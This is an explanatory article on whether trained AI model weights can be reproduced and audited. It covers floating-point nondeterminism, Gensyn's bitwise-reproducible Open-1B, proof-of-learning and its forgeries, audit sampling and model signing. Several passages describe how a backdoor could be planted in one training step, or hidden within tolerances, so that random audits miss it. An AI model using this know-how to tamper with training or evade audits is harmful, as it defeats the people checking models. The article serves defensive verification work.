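The format keeps 24 significant binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Around 100 million, the numbers it can store are 8 apart. The exact result of -100,000,000 + 1 is -99,999,999, which falls between two of them, so the computer rounds it to -100,000,000 and the 1 is lost. In the top line, the two large numbers cancel before the 1 is added, so nothing needs rounding.

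Floating-point addition is not associative. Each sum is rounded, so the grouping of the additions can change the result. Much of AI training uses 16-bit formats, which round more coarsely. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two NVIDIA GPUs multiply the same short lists of 16-bit numbers and add up the products. The exact answer is 0.002. The A100 gives 0.0020, but the L40S gives 0. Neither chip is faulty, but their designs add and round in different ways.

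### What can vary in one training step

In each training step, the computer runs a batch of examples through the network and measures how wrong the predictions were. It then works backwards to find how a small change to each weight would affect the error. These values make up the gradient, which the computer uses to adjust every weight slightly. A long run repeats this tens of thousands of times or more.

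The batch itself may differ. Data-loading software usually divides the examples among the machines, so a cluster of a different size gets its batches in a different order, even with the same random seed. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *Open-1B*, had to write their own data loader to avoid this. *On the Design Space of Discrete Diffusion Online Adaptation for Molecular Optimization* (2026) also notes that if several processes load data in parallel, the order in which batches arrive can depend on how the operating system schedules those processes.

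Training also needs random numbers, for example to set the initial weights. The same seed gives different numbers on a CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU, because each uses a different generator. Even on NVIDIA GPUs, the numbers can depend on how the program divides the work within the chip.

Most of the calculation is multiplying large tables of numbers. Each entry in the result is a sum of many products, often thousands. A GPU splits this sum among parallel threads, which each add up a share and then combine their partial sums. A GPU with more processing units may split the sum differently, so the rounding happens in different places.

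Software also affects the split. A kernel (unrelated to the Linux kernel) is a small program that carries out such an operation on a GPU, and there are usually several kernels for the same multiplication. NVIDIA's library chooses one based on the size of the tables, using unpublished rules. Other software times many versions on the machine and keeps the fastest. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) shows that a choice made purely for speed, such as the size of the blocks into which a kernel cuts the tables, can change the bits of the result. A driver update can also change them, because the driver sometimes translates a kernel into machine code when the program loads it.

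Many chips have an instruction called a fused multiply-add, which multiplies two numbers, adds a third, and rounds once instead of twice. For example, a chip that keeps three significant digits might have to compute 1.23 × 4.56 + 0.0058. The exact product is 5.6088. With separate instructions, the chip rounds this to 5.61, adds 0.0058, and rounds again to 5.62. With a fused instruction, it adds 0.0058 to the exact product and rounds 5.6146 to 5.61. Compilers determine when the fused instruction is used, and this varies with the hardware.

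Chips also differ in how they handle numbers extremely close to zero, which are slow to process. Apple's GPUs replace them with zero, while NVIDIA's GPUs and ordinary processors normally keep them.

Two runs on the same GPU can also differ. A common cause is attention, the part of a language model that relates each word to the others. To compute attention's gradients quickly, the GPU's processing units add their contributions to the same totals in memory, each as soon as it finishes. Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *DASH* that the order in which the units finish is uncontrolled, so the totals round differently from run to run. Most of the other operations in a language model can be kept in a fixed order with little slowdown.

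Finally, large runs split each batch among many GPUs, which add up their gradients before updating the weights. How the gradients are grouped in this sum depends on the number of GPUs and how the software divides the work among them.

### How a difference in the last bit grows

After one step, two runs may have weights that differ only in their last bits. The next step starts from those weights, so its gradients also differ slightly, and the runs would drift apart even if all later additions happened in the same order.

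In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) isolated this effect by removing every other source of variation. They copied a small image-recognition network, changed one copy slightly, and trained both copies with the same data in the same order. Changing a single weight at the start was enough to make the copies learn different solutions. They tested this by blending the weights of the two trained networks. If both had found essentially the same solution, the blend should have worked about as well as either one, but it did much worse. Reordering the neurons to line the networks up did not help.

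The same small changes had much less effect when Kwok and colleagues made them after just 0.5% of the training, and halfway through training, only very large changes mattered. The distance between the copies also did not grow exponentially, unlike in a simple chaotic system. An ordinary run is probably less stable than these experiments suggest, because it adds new rounding differences at every step.

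Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) report the best recent measurements for language models in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They started three runs of a model with a billion weights from identical initial weights, with the same seed, code, settings and type of GPU. After one step, at least 93 of the model's 99 blocks of weights differed between runs. The training log didn't show this at first, because it printed the error to only four digits, which matched across runs until somewhere between step 7 and step 26.

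They also repeated a full training run of a model from DataDecide, a public collection of language models. The table gives the distance between two sets of weights divided by the size of one set. Two unrelated sets of equal size would be about 1.41 apart.

| Model size | Step | Seeds | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | 1 | same | 0.0000025 |
| 1 billion weights | 100 | same | 0.019–0.020 |
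| 150 million weights | 1,250 | same | 1.12 |
| 150 million weights | 1,250 | different | 1.41 |
| 1 billion weights | 69,369 (end) | same | 1.34 |
| 1 billion weights | 69,369 (end) | different | 1.42 |

By the end of training, the original model and its rerun with the same seed were 94% as far apart as two models trained from different seeds, so fixing the seed had barely brought the weights closer together.

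The set-ups in the full-length comparison were not identical. DataDecide had published its models without the training settings, so Chang and colleagues reconstructed the settings from scripts, and they could not match the original GPUs or the exact library versions. But these differences probably explain little of the distance between the weights. With the smaller model, two runs on Chang and colleagues' own machines were 1.12 apart at step 1,250, almost as far as one of those runs was from DataDecide's version (1.15).

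A model with different weights can perform about as well as the original. On eleven sets of text not used in its training, the finished 150-million-weight rerun scored within 2% of the original at predicting words.

Runs that start from an already trained model stay closer together. Chang and colleagues further trained their models to follow instructions. When they repeated this stage with the same seed and settings, the two results were a little under a fifth as far apart as results from different seeds, though this figure comes from a single pair. Changing how the GPUs shared the data and summed the gradients raised the figure to about a quarter. They made this change because it made part of the training three times as fast. The smaller distances fit with Kwok and colleagues' finding that trained networks are usually far more stable than new ones.

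### What deterministic modes guarantee

Donaghy and colleagues distinguish determinism from bitwise reproducibility, which people often confuse. A calculation is deterministic if it gives the same result every time on the same machine with the same setup. It is bitwise reproducible if it gives exactly the same bits on different kinds of hardware, which is much harder to achieve.

Training software usually guarantees repeatable results only when the software and hardware setup stays the same. PyTorch, the most widely used framework, has a deterministic mode that replaces operations whose results can differ between runs, and stops with an error if it has no replacement. According to Yang and colleagues, the guarantee covers only one release of PyTorch on one platform. Intel's mathematics library sets even narrower conditions, requiring the same program, processor instructions and number of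 threads.

Within those limits, training can be made deterministic. *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026) describes small medical models that had identical hashes after two training runs on the same hardware. It reports that PyTorch's deterministic mode adds 20–30% to training time, but that replacing a single nondeterministic operation by hand added only about 1% for one of the models.

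Making attention deterministic causes a larger slowdown, because the processing units have to wait their turn to add to the totals. Qiang and colleagues report that the deterministic mode of FlashAttention-3, a popular implementation, slows its gradient calculation by up to 37.9%. *FoldAttention* (2026) gives a maximum of 25% for the newer FlashAttention-4. These figures are for attention alone, so the whole run slows down by less. Qiang and colleagues recovered some of the lost speed by rearranging the work so that the units wait less, which made the deterministic calculation up to 1.28 times as fast.

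Large developers can evidently make training deterministic. The Chinese company DeepSeek did so for the whole training system of its V4 model. According to Yang and colleagues, DeepSeek wrote its own matrix multiplication library and gave each processing unit a separate place to store its contributions, which the GPU then adds in a fixed order. Engineers want determinism mainly so that, if a run costing millions of dollars suddenly goes wrong, they can repeat it exactly and look for the cause.

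A deterministic mode is much less useful to an outsider who wants to check the weights. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained a model on three types of NVIDIA GPU with the same seed, software version and deterministic settings, and still got different results. The GPUs have different numbers of processing units and amounts of fast memory, so they divide the sums differently. A new software release may use different kernels. Changing the cluster size may change both the order of the batches and the grouping of the gradients.

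A single training run may use more than one type of GPU. *Brain-Aligned Latent Actions* (2026), a paper on robot control, reports that one of its training runs moved from an A100 to an A10 and back. Pausing and resuming on the same type of GPU gave results bit-identical to those of an uninterrupted run, but each move between the two types broke this exact match. To repeat this run bit for bit, someone would need both types of GPU and would have to switch between them at the same steps.

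To repeat a training run exactly, a rebuilder would need something like Debian's .buildinfo file that also listed the GPU model, the driver, the number of GPUs and any changes during the run. They would also need the same hardware, which for a large model could mean thousands of GPUs that may no longer be on sale. The alternative is to make every machine calculate in the same order, as the RepOps library does. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) reports an overhead of around 60% for training a small Llama model with this library.

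### Why a mismatch stops being a warning

When a Debian package has been reproducible for years and a rebuild no longer matches, someone has a reason to investigate. A mismatch between two sets of model weights gives no such reason, because an honest rerun of the training will almost always produce different weights unless the developer has controlled all these sources of variation. A model with a backdoor would also fail to match, so comparing hashes can't distinguish a backdoor from ordinary variation.

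Researchers cope with this variation by averaging results over several seeds. *On the Design Space of Discrete Diffusion Online Adaptation for Molecular Optimization*, for example, uses five. This is reasonable for testing whether a training method works, but it doesn't help someone check whether a particular file is what its developer says it is.

Rounding differences are harder to handle than build timestamps, which also make honest builds differ. A developer can set timestamps to a fixed value, or a comparison tool can ignore them, without affecting what the program does. But rounding differences spread through nearly all of the weights, which determine what the model does. Nobody can remove the rounding differences from a finished model to check for other differences.

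Accepting weights that are close enough, instead of requiring identical ones, does not work for a complete run. A tolerance wide enough for Chang and colleagues' honest rerun would have to allow a distance of 1.34, but models from different seeds are only 1.42 apart. A backdoored model could also fall within that tolerance. Donaghy and colleagues note that a few training examples can be enough to add a backdoor, and a short period of extra training on them would probably move the weights much less than an honest rerun does.

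Comparing short stretches of training is more promising. In a method called proof-of-learning, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at different points in the run. A verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the next few training steps, and accepts the developer's next checkpoint if it is close to the verifier's result. Honest runs are still fairly close after a short stretch, and in Chang and colleagues' test they were about 2% apart after 100 steps.

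The verifier still has to choose a tolerance loose enough to pass honest developers but tight enough to reject false records. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, argue that nobody understands the effects of noise on training well enough to choose the best value, and they produced false records that passed the checks. An attacker who knows the tolerance could also make a small change in every stretch of training, always in the same direction. Each change might look like rounding, but together they could add up to something the developer never intended.

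Tolerances can work for smaller pieces of a calculation. In *TAO*, Yao, Su and colleagues (2025) check the output of a finished model one operation at a time. They measured how much honest results for each operation vary between four types of GPU and used that variation to set the tolerances. No honest result failed, and none of the attacks they tried got through, even when they tripled the tolerances. Tolerances based on the largest theoretically possible rounding error were often 100 to 1,000 times looser, and on one language model they let up to 2.4% of attacks through.

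This is good evidence that a tolerance doesn't have to leave room for an attack. But Yao and colleagues tested models that were answering requests, which doesn't change their weights. In training, any error that a verifier accepts becomes part of the weights for the next step, so limits that are safe for one operation may not be safe over tens of thousands of steps.

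## Replaying a training run to check its weights

Researchers have tried to check models by replaying parts of their training since at least 2021. *Proof-of-Learning*, published that year, proposed a way for developers to show that they had done the computing behind a model, so that someone who had merely copied the weights could not take credit for it. A verifier repeats short stretches of the training with data that the developer supplies, starting with those where the weights changed most, and compares the results with the developer's checkpoints. The method was meant to ensure that forging such a record would take at least as much computing as honest training.

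Five months later, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) described a forgery that takes less computation. The forger starts with a copy of the finished weights and honestly trains a separate model for a short while. The forger then adds faint noise to some training examples so that one more training step on them moves this model's weights to the copied ones. Fang and colleagues explain that the honest training can be short enough for the whole forgery to take less computation than real training. A verifier who repeats the last step gets a result close enough to accept.

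The forger needs some control over the data and a verifier that tolerates small differences. The verifier can rule out both by requiring identical bits and knowing in advance which data each step should use. But then honest people using different computers must also get identical bits.

### How Gensyn trained Open-1B

In September 2026 the company Gensyn released Open-1B, which Donaghy and colleagues call the first fully auditable open-source language model. It has 1.61 billion weights and was trained on 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Anyone can repeat any step of its training on an NVIDIA or Apple GPU, or on an ordinary processor, and should get exactly the same bits as Gensyn. Gensyn published the training data, the training code, a hash for every step and a checkpoint for every hundredth step.

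Gensyn has a commercial reason to work on this. According to Arun and colleagues, the company is building a market where anyone can rent out computing power, whether from a data centre or a MacBook, and buyers need a way to check strangers' work.

The calculations run on RepOps, Gensyn's library of bitwise reproducible operations. When RepOps multiplies two tables of numbers, it computes many entries of the result in parallel, since they don't affect each other, but adds up the products within each entry in a fixed order. It never uses the fused multiply-add instruction, and on every chip it replaces numbers extremely close to zero with zero. It also computes each random number from the seed and a position in a list, so the number doesn't depend on which chip computes it or how many others are running.

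In 2025, RepOps could guarantee matching results only for programs that ran on a single GPU. Open-1B was trained on 48 NVIDIA H100 GPUs, eight in each of six servers, so Gensyn also had to fix the order of the data and of the sums that combine the GPUs' results.

Gensyn defined the training data as one long sequence of passages that depends only on the seed and the list of files. Seeded random generators choose which source supplies the next document and shuffle the documents within each source. The software then joins the documents and cuts the text into passages of equal length. Each training step uses the same passages regardless of how many GPUs share the work. With 48 GPUs, the first GPU processes passages 0, 48, 96 and so on, while with 24 it would process 0, 24, 48 and so on.

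Each server adds the gradients of its eight GPUs in numerical order. The cluster then combines the totals from the six servers, here called A to F, in pairs:

    ((A + B) + (C + D)) + (E + F)

Even a simple average can come out differently on different machines. When a program divides by a whole number, an ordinary processor rounds the exact quotient, while NVIDIA's software multiplies by a rounded reciprocal, so the last bit of the result can differ. Gensyn's code avoids this by always multiplying by the same stored reciprocal.

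### Repeating the cluster's work on one machine

An auditor doesn't need 48 GPUs to repeat a step, because one machine can do the work of each GPU in turn. In a typical step, every GPU processed six small batches of four passages. The auditor's computer does the following:

1. It loads the last published checkpoint before the step. This contains the weights and also the optimizer's state, mainly running averages of earlier gradients, which affect how far each weight moves.
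2. It computes the gradients for the first GPU's six batches and adds them up, then does the same for the second GPU, and so on.
3. It adds the GPUs' totals in the same order as the servers did, and the servers' totals in the same pairs.
4. It updates the weights, hashes the result and compares the hash with the published one.

The computer can add each gradient to a running total and then discard the gradient. It only has to keep a few totals for the pairing, and can store the ones it isn't using on disk.

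This saves memory but not computation. One H100, running at the speed each H100 reached on a single eight-GPU server, would need about 15 minutes for a typical step and 2.4 years for the whole run. A home graphics card would take longer. A full audit therefore needs computing on the same scale as the original training, whereas rebuilding most Debian packages takes so little computing that volunteers can do it all the time. Donaghy and colleagues propose dividing the work among many auditors who each check a few steps.

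They have some evidence that a training run can be replayed. Technical problems interrupted their run, so they completed it in seven segments. Each restart began from an earlier checkpoint and repeated some steps, and they compared the new hashes for those steps with the old ones. This tested the training system on its own cluster, where matching the results is easier than on a laptop.

Donaghy and colleagues do not say how many steps outsiders have audited, and as of early December 2026 nobody appears to have published an independent audit of any part of the run. Until someone does, users can rely only on Gensyn's claim that the published hashes match the published data.

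Gensyn describes RepOps as proprietary, which is a further weakness. If every auditor runs the same library, a mistake or backdoor in it could give them all the same wrong result, as a backdoored compiler could for Debian's rebuilders. Comparing its results with those of an independently written library that adds numbers in the same order would be a good test, much like Wheeler's use of a second compiler.

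### The price of identical bits

The table gives training speed in thousands of tokens per second, with the slowdown compared with PyTorch in brackets.

| Software | One server | Six servers |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, 16-bit | 288 | 1,136 |
| RepOps, 16-bit | 23.6 (12.2×) | 129.1 (8.8×) |
| RepOps, 8-bit | 42.1 (6.8×) | 217.5 (5.2×) |
| RepOps, 8-bit, with a hash for every step | 40.0 (7.2×) | 169.4 (6.7×) |

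Gensyn trained Open-1B with 8-bit numbers in most of its large multiplications, because the 16-bit version of RepOps was too slow. Donaghy and colleagues say reproducible training takes about five times as long as optimised PyTorch, based on the figure for six servers without hashing. The actual run hashed every step, so it took closer to seven times as long. They expect to remove most of the delay from hashing by computing the hashes on the GPUs.

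The slowdown is smaller on six servers partly because PyTorch lost more of its speed to the cluster's slow network. On a faster network the slowdown might be larger. The fixed order also makes communication slower. Combining gradients across two servers took 1.13 times as long as with NVIDIA's standard method, but across six it took 3.54 times as long. A method based on pairs doesn't suit six servers well, so eight might do relatively better, but the extra communication time could matter much more in a cluster of thousands of GPUs.

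These slowdowns are far larger than the roughly 60% that Arun and colleagues reported for RepOps on a small Llama model. They ran both RepOps and PyTorch with 32-bit numbers, whereas the new comparison is with 16-bit PyTorch, which can use the special multiplication circuits in NVIDIA's chips. This probably explains most of the difference. The earlier figure also depended on the GPU. On an older T4, training the same model took almost five times as long with RepOps as with PyTorch.

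The 8-bit numbers also made the model slightly worse. For comparison, Donaghy and colleagues trained the same design with 16-bit PyTorch on the same data in the same order. Open-1B's final loss was about 0.2 nats higher than the 16-bit model's, so it gave the correct next token about 18% less probability on a typical prediction. Most of this gap comes from the lower precision rather than the fixed order of operations, but Gensyn chose the lower precision to make the fixed order practical.

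The slowdown also limited how much training Gensyn could do. OLMo 2 1B, an open model of similar size, was trained on ten times as many tokens and averages 31.9 on a set of standard tests, while Open-1B averages 25.4. Training Open-1B took 48 GPUs about a month, which makes it a small model by current standards. Open-1B shows that a whole training run can be bitwise reproducible, but few developers would accept a sevenfold slowdown for a large model.

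### How many steps auditors have to check

Suppose someone with access to Gensyn's cluster had trained the model on a few secret documents during one step and published the hash of the resulting weights. An auditor who repeated that step with the declared data would get a different hash, but one who repeated any later step would find nothing wrong, because the cluster computed those steps correctly from the altered weights. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) makes the general point that such an alteration stays in the model but causes a mismatch only at the step where it was made.

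If k of the run's n steps are altered, a check of one randomly chosen step misses the alteration with probability 1 − k/n. If auditors make m such checks independently, all of them miss it with probability

    (1 − k/n)^m

Open-1B's training took 80,957 steps. The middle columns show the chance that the alteration escapes.

| Altered steps | 100 checks | 1,000 checks | 10,000 checks | Checks for a 95% chance of catching it |
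|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 98.8% | 88.4% | about 242,500 |
| 10 | 98.8% | 88.4% | 29.1% | about 24,250 |
| 100 | 88.4% | 29.1% | under 0.001% | about 2,420 |
| 1,000 | 28.9% | under 0.001% | practically 0 | about 240 |

Random checks work well against a developer who cheats on many training steps, for example by skipping a tenth of them to save money, but they are nearly useless against someone who needs to cheat on only one.

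An attacker may need to tamper with only one training step to plant a backdoor. Souly and colleagues (2025) found that a small number of poisoned documents can be enough, and a typical step of Open-1B's training used 4.7 million tokens, or about 3,500 documents of average length. Later training might weaken a backdoor planted in a single step, but an attacker could choose a step near the end, when the steps were twice as large.

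The first row of the table also shows that auditors who pick steps at random would need three times as many checks as there are steps to have a 95% chance of catching one altered step, because they would keep repeating each other's work. If they divided the run among themselves, they could cover all 80,957 steps with one check each. In practice they would divide it into about 810 blocks of 100 steps, since each published checkpoint starts a new block. Replaying one block would take roughly a day on an H100.

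Even if auditors check every block, a user has to trust their reports. An attacker could volunteer to check the altered block and report a match, so each block needs several auditors who are unlikely to collude. One honest rebuilder is enough to expose a tampered Debian package, but an honest auditor of Open-1B will notice an alteration only if they check the altered block.

Auditors might do better by focusing on suspicious steps. Xia and colleagues tested this for customers who pay another company to fine-tune a model (train a finished model further) and want to check the work. Their system records how much the loss and the weights changed at every step, and checks the most unusual steps more often. The company has to commit to its records before anyone draws the random sample, so it can't wait to see which steps will be checked and then alter their records. Open-1B's hashes are already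 public, which has the same effect.

The results depended on the kind of cheating. In a 100-step run, Xia and colleagues quadrupled the learning rate (how far the weights move) at five steps. With random sampling, an auditor needed 37 checks for a 90% chance of picking one of those steps. With the suspicion scores, 12 were enough, and the audit took about half as long. But when they skipped the weight update at five steps, none of the five looked unusual, and the auditor needed 46 checks. They set these numbers of checks knowing which steps they had altered, which a real auditor wouldn't know.

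A few poisoned documents among 3,500 might hardly change the loss or the size of the update, so suspicion scores would probably not help much against a careful backdoor. Checking every step seems to be the only good defense against that kind of attack.

Replaying a training run doesn't help if the published data contains poisoned documents. Open-1B's training mix contains 332 million documents, mostly web pages, and Gensyn relied largely on filtering that other people had already done. If some of those documents planted a backdoor in the model, an honest replay would reproduce it exactly. Xia and colleagues likewise leave harmful data that the customer has already approved out of scope. As with the malicious code in xz, someone would have to find the problem in the source, which for a model includes the training data. Open-1B's data is at least available to search.

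### Settling a disagreement

When an auditor reports a mismatch, Gensyn might reply that the auditor made a mistake. A third person could repeat the disputed work, but that would be expensive for a long stretch of training. Arun and colleagues designed Verde so that a referee with an ordinary computer could settle the dispute. They assume that two parties, here called trainers, have both done the same training run and ended with different weights.

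The referee first finds the step where the two trainers' runs diverged. Both trainers send hashes of, say, 20 checkpoints spread over the run, and the referee looks for the first pair that differs. The trainers then rerun only the stretch just before that pair, with 20 new checkpoints closer together. For a run as long as Open-1B's, this would narrow the dispute to about 4,050 steps, then 200, then 10, then one. In total, the trainers rerun less than 6% of the training. Saving more checkpoints reduces the repeated work further but takes more storage.

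A single step still consists of many operations, such as matrix multiplications. Each trainer therefore sends a hash for every operation in the disputed step, covering its inputs and outputs, and the referee finds the first operation where the hashes differ. Then there are three possibilities:

- The trainers list different operations, or connect them differently. The referee compares both versions with the agreed design of the model.
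- They used different inputs. Each has to show that their input came from the checkpoint they had both accepted, or from an earlier operation on which they agreed, and only the honest trainer can.
- They started with the same inputs but got different outputs. The referee repeats that one operation.

The referee has to do some of the model's arithmetic only in the last case. Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

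If at least one trainer is honest, the referee will accept the correct result. If both are dishonest and submit different results, the referee will reject one and accept the other, which is also wrong. If both submit the same wrong result, there is no dispute, so nobody checks it. The trainers should therefore be unlikely to collude or to share a fault, as they could if both rent machines in the same data centre.

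Verde at least doubles the computation needed for training, because two parties each have to do the whole run. The extra computation makes sense for a customer buying computing from strangers. For a released model like Open-1B, the second half of the method may be more useful. If Gensyn and an auditor disagreed about one step, they could compare the operations in that step without either repeating the whole run.

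A cryptographic proof of correct training would remove the need for a second trainer to repeat the run. But Arun and colleagues estimate that producing one takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the training itself. Other researchers are still looking for ways to trust the training without trusting the trainer, an aim stated in the title of *Training Witnesses* (2026).

### Imitating the trainer's chip

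RepOps is slow because it makes every chip calculate in a way that all the others can reproduce. Alternatively, the developer's GPUs can calculate normally, and the auditor can imitate their calculations.

The simplest way to reproduce a training run exactly is to replay it on the same type of GPU. Xia and colleagues turned on deterministic settings and repeated 2,100 steps of fine-tuning on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, and every step matched bit for bit. On a 7-billion-weight model, their method slowed training by 13% to 50%, depending on the length of the text, which is a much smaller slowdown than with RepOps. But the auditor needs the same software versions as well as the same type of GPU.

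To let an auditor replay training on a different GPU, Srivastava and colleagues calculate with extra precision, round the results, and record which way the developer's machine rounded in close cases so that the auditor's machine can round the same way. According to Arun and colleagues, this slows training by 20% to 40% and produces 18 MB of rounding records per step for a model with 1.5 billion weights. They also object that the differences between chips are not guaranteed to always be small enough for the extra precision to absorb.

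Badash and colleagues want auditors to be able to reproduce a GPU's results on an ordinary processor. NVIDIA doesn't fully document how its multiplication circuits, called Tensor Cores, add numbers, so they worked it out from experiments. For example, they made an A100 multiply numbers whose products were 1, −1 and a tiny third value, with these sums:

    1 − 1 + 2^-24  =  2^-24
    1 − 1 + 2^-25  =  0

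The exact answer to the second sum is 2^-25, so the chip must have lost the small number before the two large ones cancelled. This showed that the chip lines up all the numbers with the largest one before adding them. It also showed how many binary digits the chip keeps. Similar sums showed that the chip cuts off the remaining digits instead of rounding to the nearest value.

Badash and colleagues found the order of addition by choosing groups of products that cancelled out and checking whether they still affected the total. An A100 adds eight products to the running total, then the next eight, while the newer H100 adds all sixteen at once and keeps one more digit. The researchers wrote these rules into a simulator, Hawkeye, whose results exactly matched those of real GPUs on all 100,000 random multiplications of 16-by-16 matrices they tested.

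The tables in a language model are much larger than 16 by 16, so an auditor also has to know how NVIDIA's cuBLAS library splits them. Yang and colleagues reverse-engineered the library's arithmetic. Their version matched cuBLAS bit for bit on H100, GB200 and GB300 GPUs, except where they found a bug in cuBLAS. They also defined a short description of everything that affects the bits of a multiplication, such as where the software splits a long sum. A developer could publish these descriptions with a training run so that auditors would know which order of operations to copy.

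Together, these results could let developers train at close to normal speed and leave most of the extra work to the auditors. Hawkeye is slow on an ordinary processor, but an auditor only needs to repeat the chosen steps once. Developers would still have to record which GPUs and software they used and make operations such as attention deterministic, because no simulator can reproduce a calculation order that changes from run to run.

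Nobody can audit a whole model this way yet. Badash and colleagues have reproduced only the multiplications and leave combining them into a complete model for future work. Attention and other operations still need to be investigated in the same way, as do chips from other manufacturers. Someone would also have to repeat the experiments whenever NVIDIA changes its design, as it did between the A100 and the H100.

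## What can be verified when training data are not disclosed

Replaying even one step of a training run takes the data that went into that step, and most companies that release model weights keep their data secret. Donaghy and colleagues sort models by how much their developers disclose:

| Tier | What the developer provides | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | Access through an app or programming interface | Claude, Gemini, Grok |
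| Open-weight | The weights | Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek, GLM |
| Open-source | The weights, the training data and the recipe | OLMo, Apertus, Marin, Pythia |
| Fully auditable | All of these, plus a way to repeat each step bit for bit | Open-1B |

An open-weight release is much like a program distributed only as machine code. People can run and analyze it, but they can't repeat the build or read what went into it. *Welcome diverse approaches to training data*, a proposal on the Open Source Initiative (OSI) forum, makes the same comparison. It calls the training data "source data" and describes a model as the output of source code applied to that data.

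Model weights are only partly comparable to machine code. Programmers rarely edit machine code, but people often train released weights further, and they don't need the original data to do it. Training data are also harder to review than source code. A reviewer can point to the line of C that caused the OpenSSH vulnerability, but nobody can read billions of words of training data and predict what a model will do.

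The developers of OLMo, Apertus and Marin publish enough for an outsider to search the data for a particular document or train a similar model. But the outsider's weights would differ because of rounding, so nobody can confirm that the published data are all the data used in training.

### Why developers keep their data secret

Copyright is one reason developers don't disclose training data, since publishing the data would reveal which works they had copied. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) reports that secrecy about the data behind large generative models has led to a growing number of legal disputes.

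Privacy is another reason to withhold training data, because medical records or private messages can't simply be published. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) add in *zkLLMPoT* that models can memorise and leak sensitive examples, which gives some institutions a reason to withhold the weights too. Developers also worry about competitors. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) predicted that commercial concerns would make them hesitant to reveal records of their training.

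Outsiders also cannot search undisclosed training data for problems. Vandendriessche and colleagues mention that Stanford researchers found images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public dataset.

### The dispute over the Open Source AI Definition

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains a widely used definition of open-source software, approved a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. According to OSI's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev*, to meet it developers must provide the weights, the code that built and trained the system, the code that created the dataset, and the complete training data. If they can't distribute the data, they may instead provide detailed information that would let others reproduce it.

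Critics object to that exception. A year later, FOSS Force (2025) listed the lack of an open data requirement first among the main complaints. Stefano Maffulli, OSI's director at the time of the release, had called version 1.0 a starting point (BigDATAwire, 2024).

One argument for the exception is that developers may rely on data they can't legally release under an open licence. OSI has also argued that data are essential for studying a system but not the "preferred form" for modifying it. A critic replied in *OSAID RC1 still mentions the freedom to study* that the definition should then stop promising the freedom to study. *Squaring the Circle of Open Source AI without Data*, another post on the forum, suggests a compromise that would require the data to be public but would not require an open licence. It points out that Amazon's cloud service already hosts Common Crawl, a popular collection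 of web pages, for free.

OSI's argument about modification is fairly strong, since fine-tuning works without the original data. But checking a model requires exactly the same data, which a description is unlikely to provide. If the description lists web pages to download, some of those pages will have changed, much as changing translations stopped a rebuilder from reproducing grep on Arch Linux.

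The argument continues. In September 2026, the Open Source Initiative (OSI) stated its preference for open source over open weights in a post titled *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026). By November it had held the first of several meetings on the definition's future, according to its *Open Source AI Salons* (2026).

### Signing the model

The easiest thing to prove about a model whose training data are undisclosed is who published it. OpenSSF Model Signing, a June 2025 standard, works for models of any size and format. The publisher lists every file in the release with its hash and signs the list (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*). Publishers can sign with their own long-lived keys or Sigstore's short-lived ones.

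NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue this way since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF also describes a prototype at Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, that signs models automatically when their authors upload them.

As with ordinary software, a valid signature doesn't show how the publisher made the files. Maruseac and colleagues hope to add information about training data and hardware later, but a signature on such information would show only that the publisher claimed it.

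Publishers also sometimes sign only part of a release. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that uses templates and settings, which people often add or change after the weights are signed. Signing the whole release and checking it whenever the model runs would prevent this attack.

The quantization of a trained model can be verified without its training data. Many people run quantized copies of models, and making one requires only the full-precision weights, a recipe, and sometimes a file of statistics about which weights matter most. Liu and Tsai tried to recreate eight quantized files from four popular repositories. They could recreate one using only the information on the model pages, and seven on ordinary PC processors once they also had the exact recipe for each part of the model and the right compiler setting for fused multiply-add.

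They never found the right build environment for the remaining file, which came from an older release of the software. They also needed the publisher's file of statistics, because recomputing them from the same text gave slightly different numbers. A publisher could make this step verifiable by including that file and adding a few lines to the model page.

### A record of the training job

A platform could also record training the way GitHub Actions records a build. In AIBoMGen, a prototype by Vandendriessche and colleagues, a developer uploads a dataset, a model and settings, and the platform trains the model. The platform hashes the inputs and outputs, signs an in-toto record of the training, and produces an AI bill of materials, which lists the datasets, software and settings used to make the model.

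AIBoMGen's training record is better evidence than a list the developer wrote by hand, and producing it added negligible overhead. But users have to trust the platform. Developers also can't run their own code on it, a restriction meant to prevent them from falsifying the record. AIBoMGen offers only a few kinds of training in TensorFlow, on tables and images, so developers can't yet use it for a large language model.

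Two common formats for software inventories, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for AI models, but few people use them, according to Vandendriessche and colleagues, who also found no built-in provenance in popular training services such as Google Colab and Amazon SageMaker. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) adds that SLSA and Sigstore, which were designed for ordinary software, largely do not cover where training data come from.

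Even a perfect provenance record may identify an undisclosed dataset only by its hash. A user would know that training had used a file with the hash b93c..., but not what the file contained.

### Publishing the hash of a secret dataset

If a developer publishes a hash of the training data before training, they can't later show a court or an auditor a cleaner dataset and claim to have used it. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) recommends putting the hash in a public log that nobody can edit.

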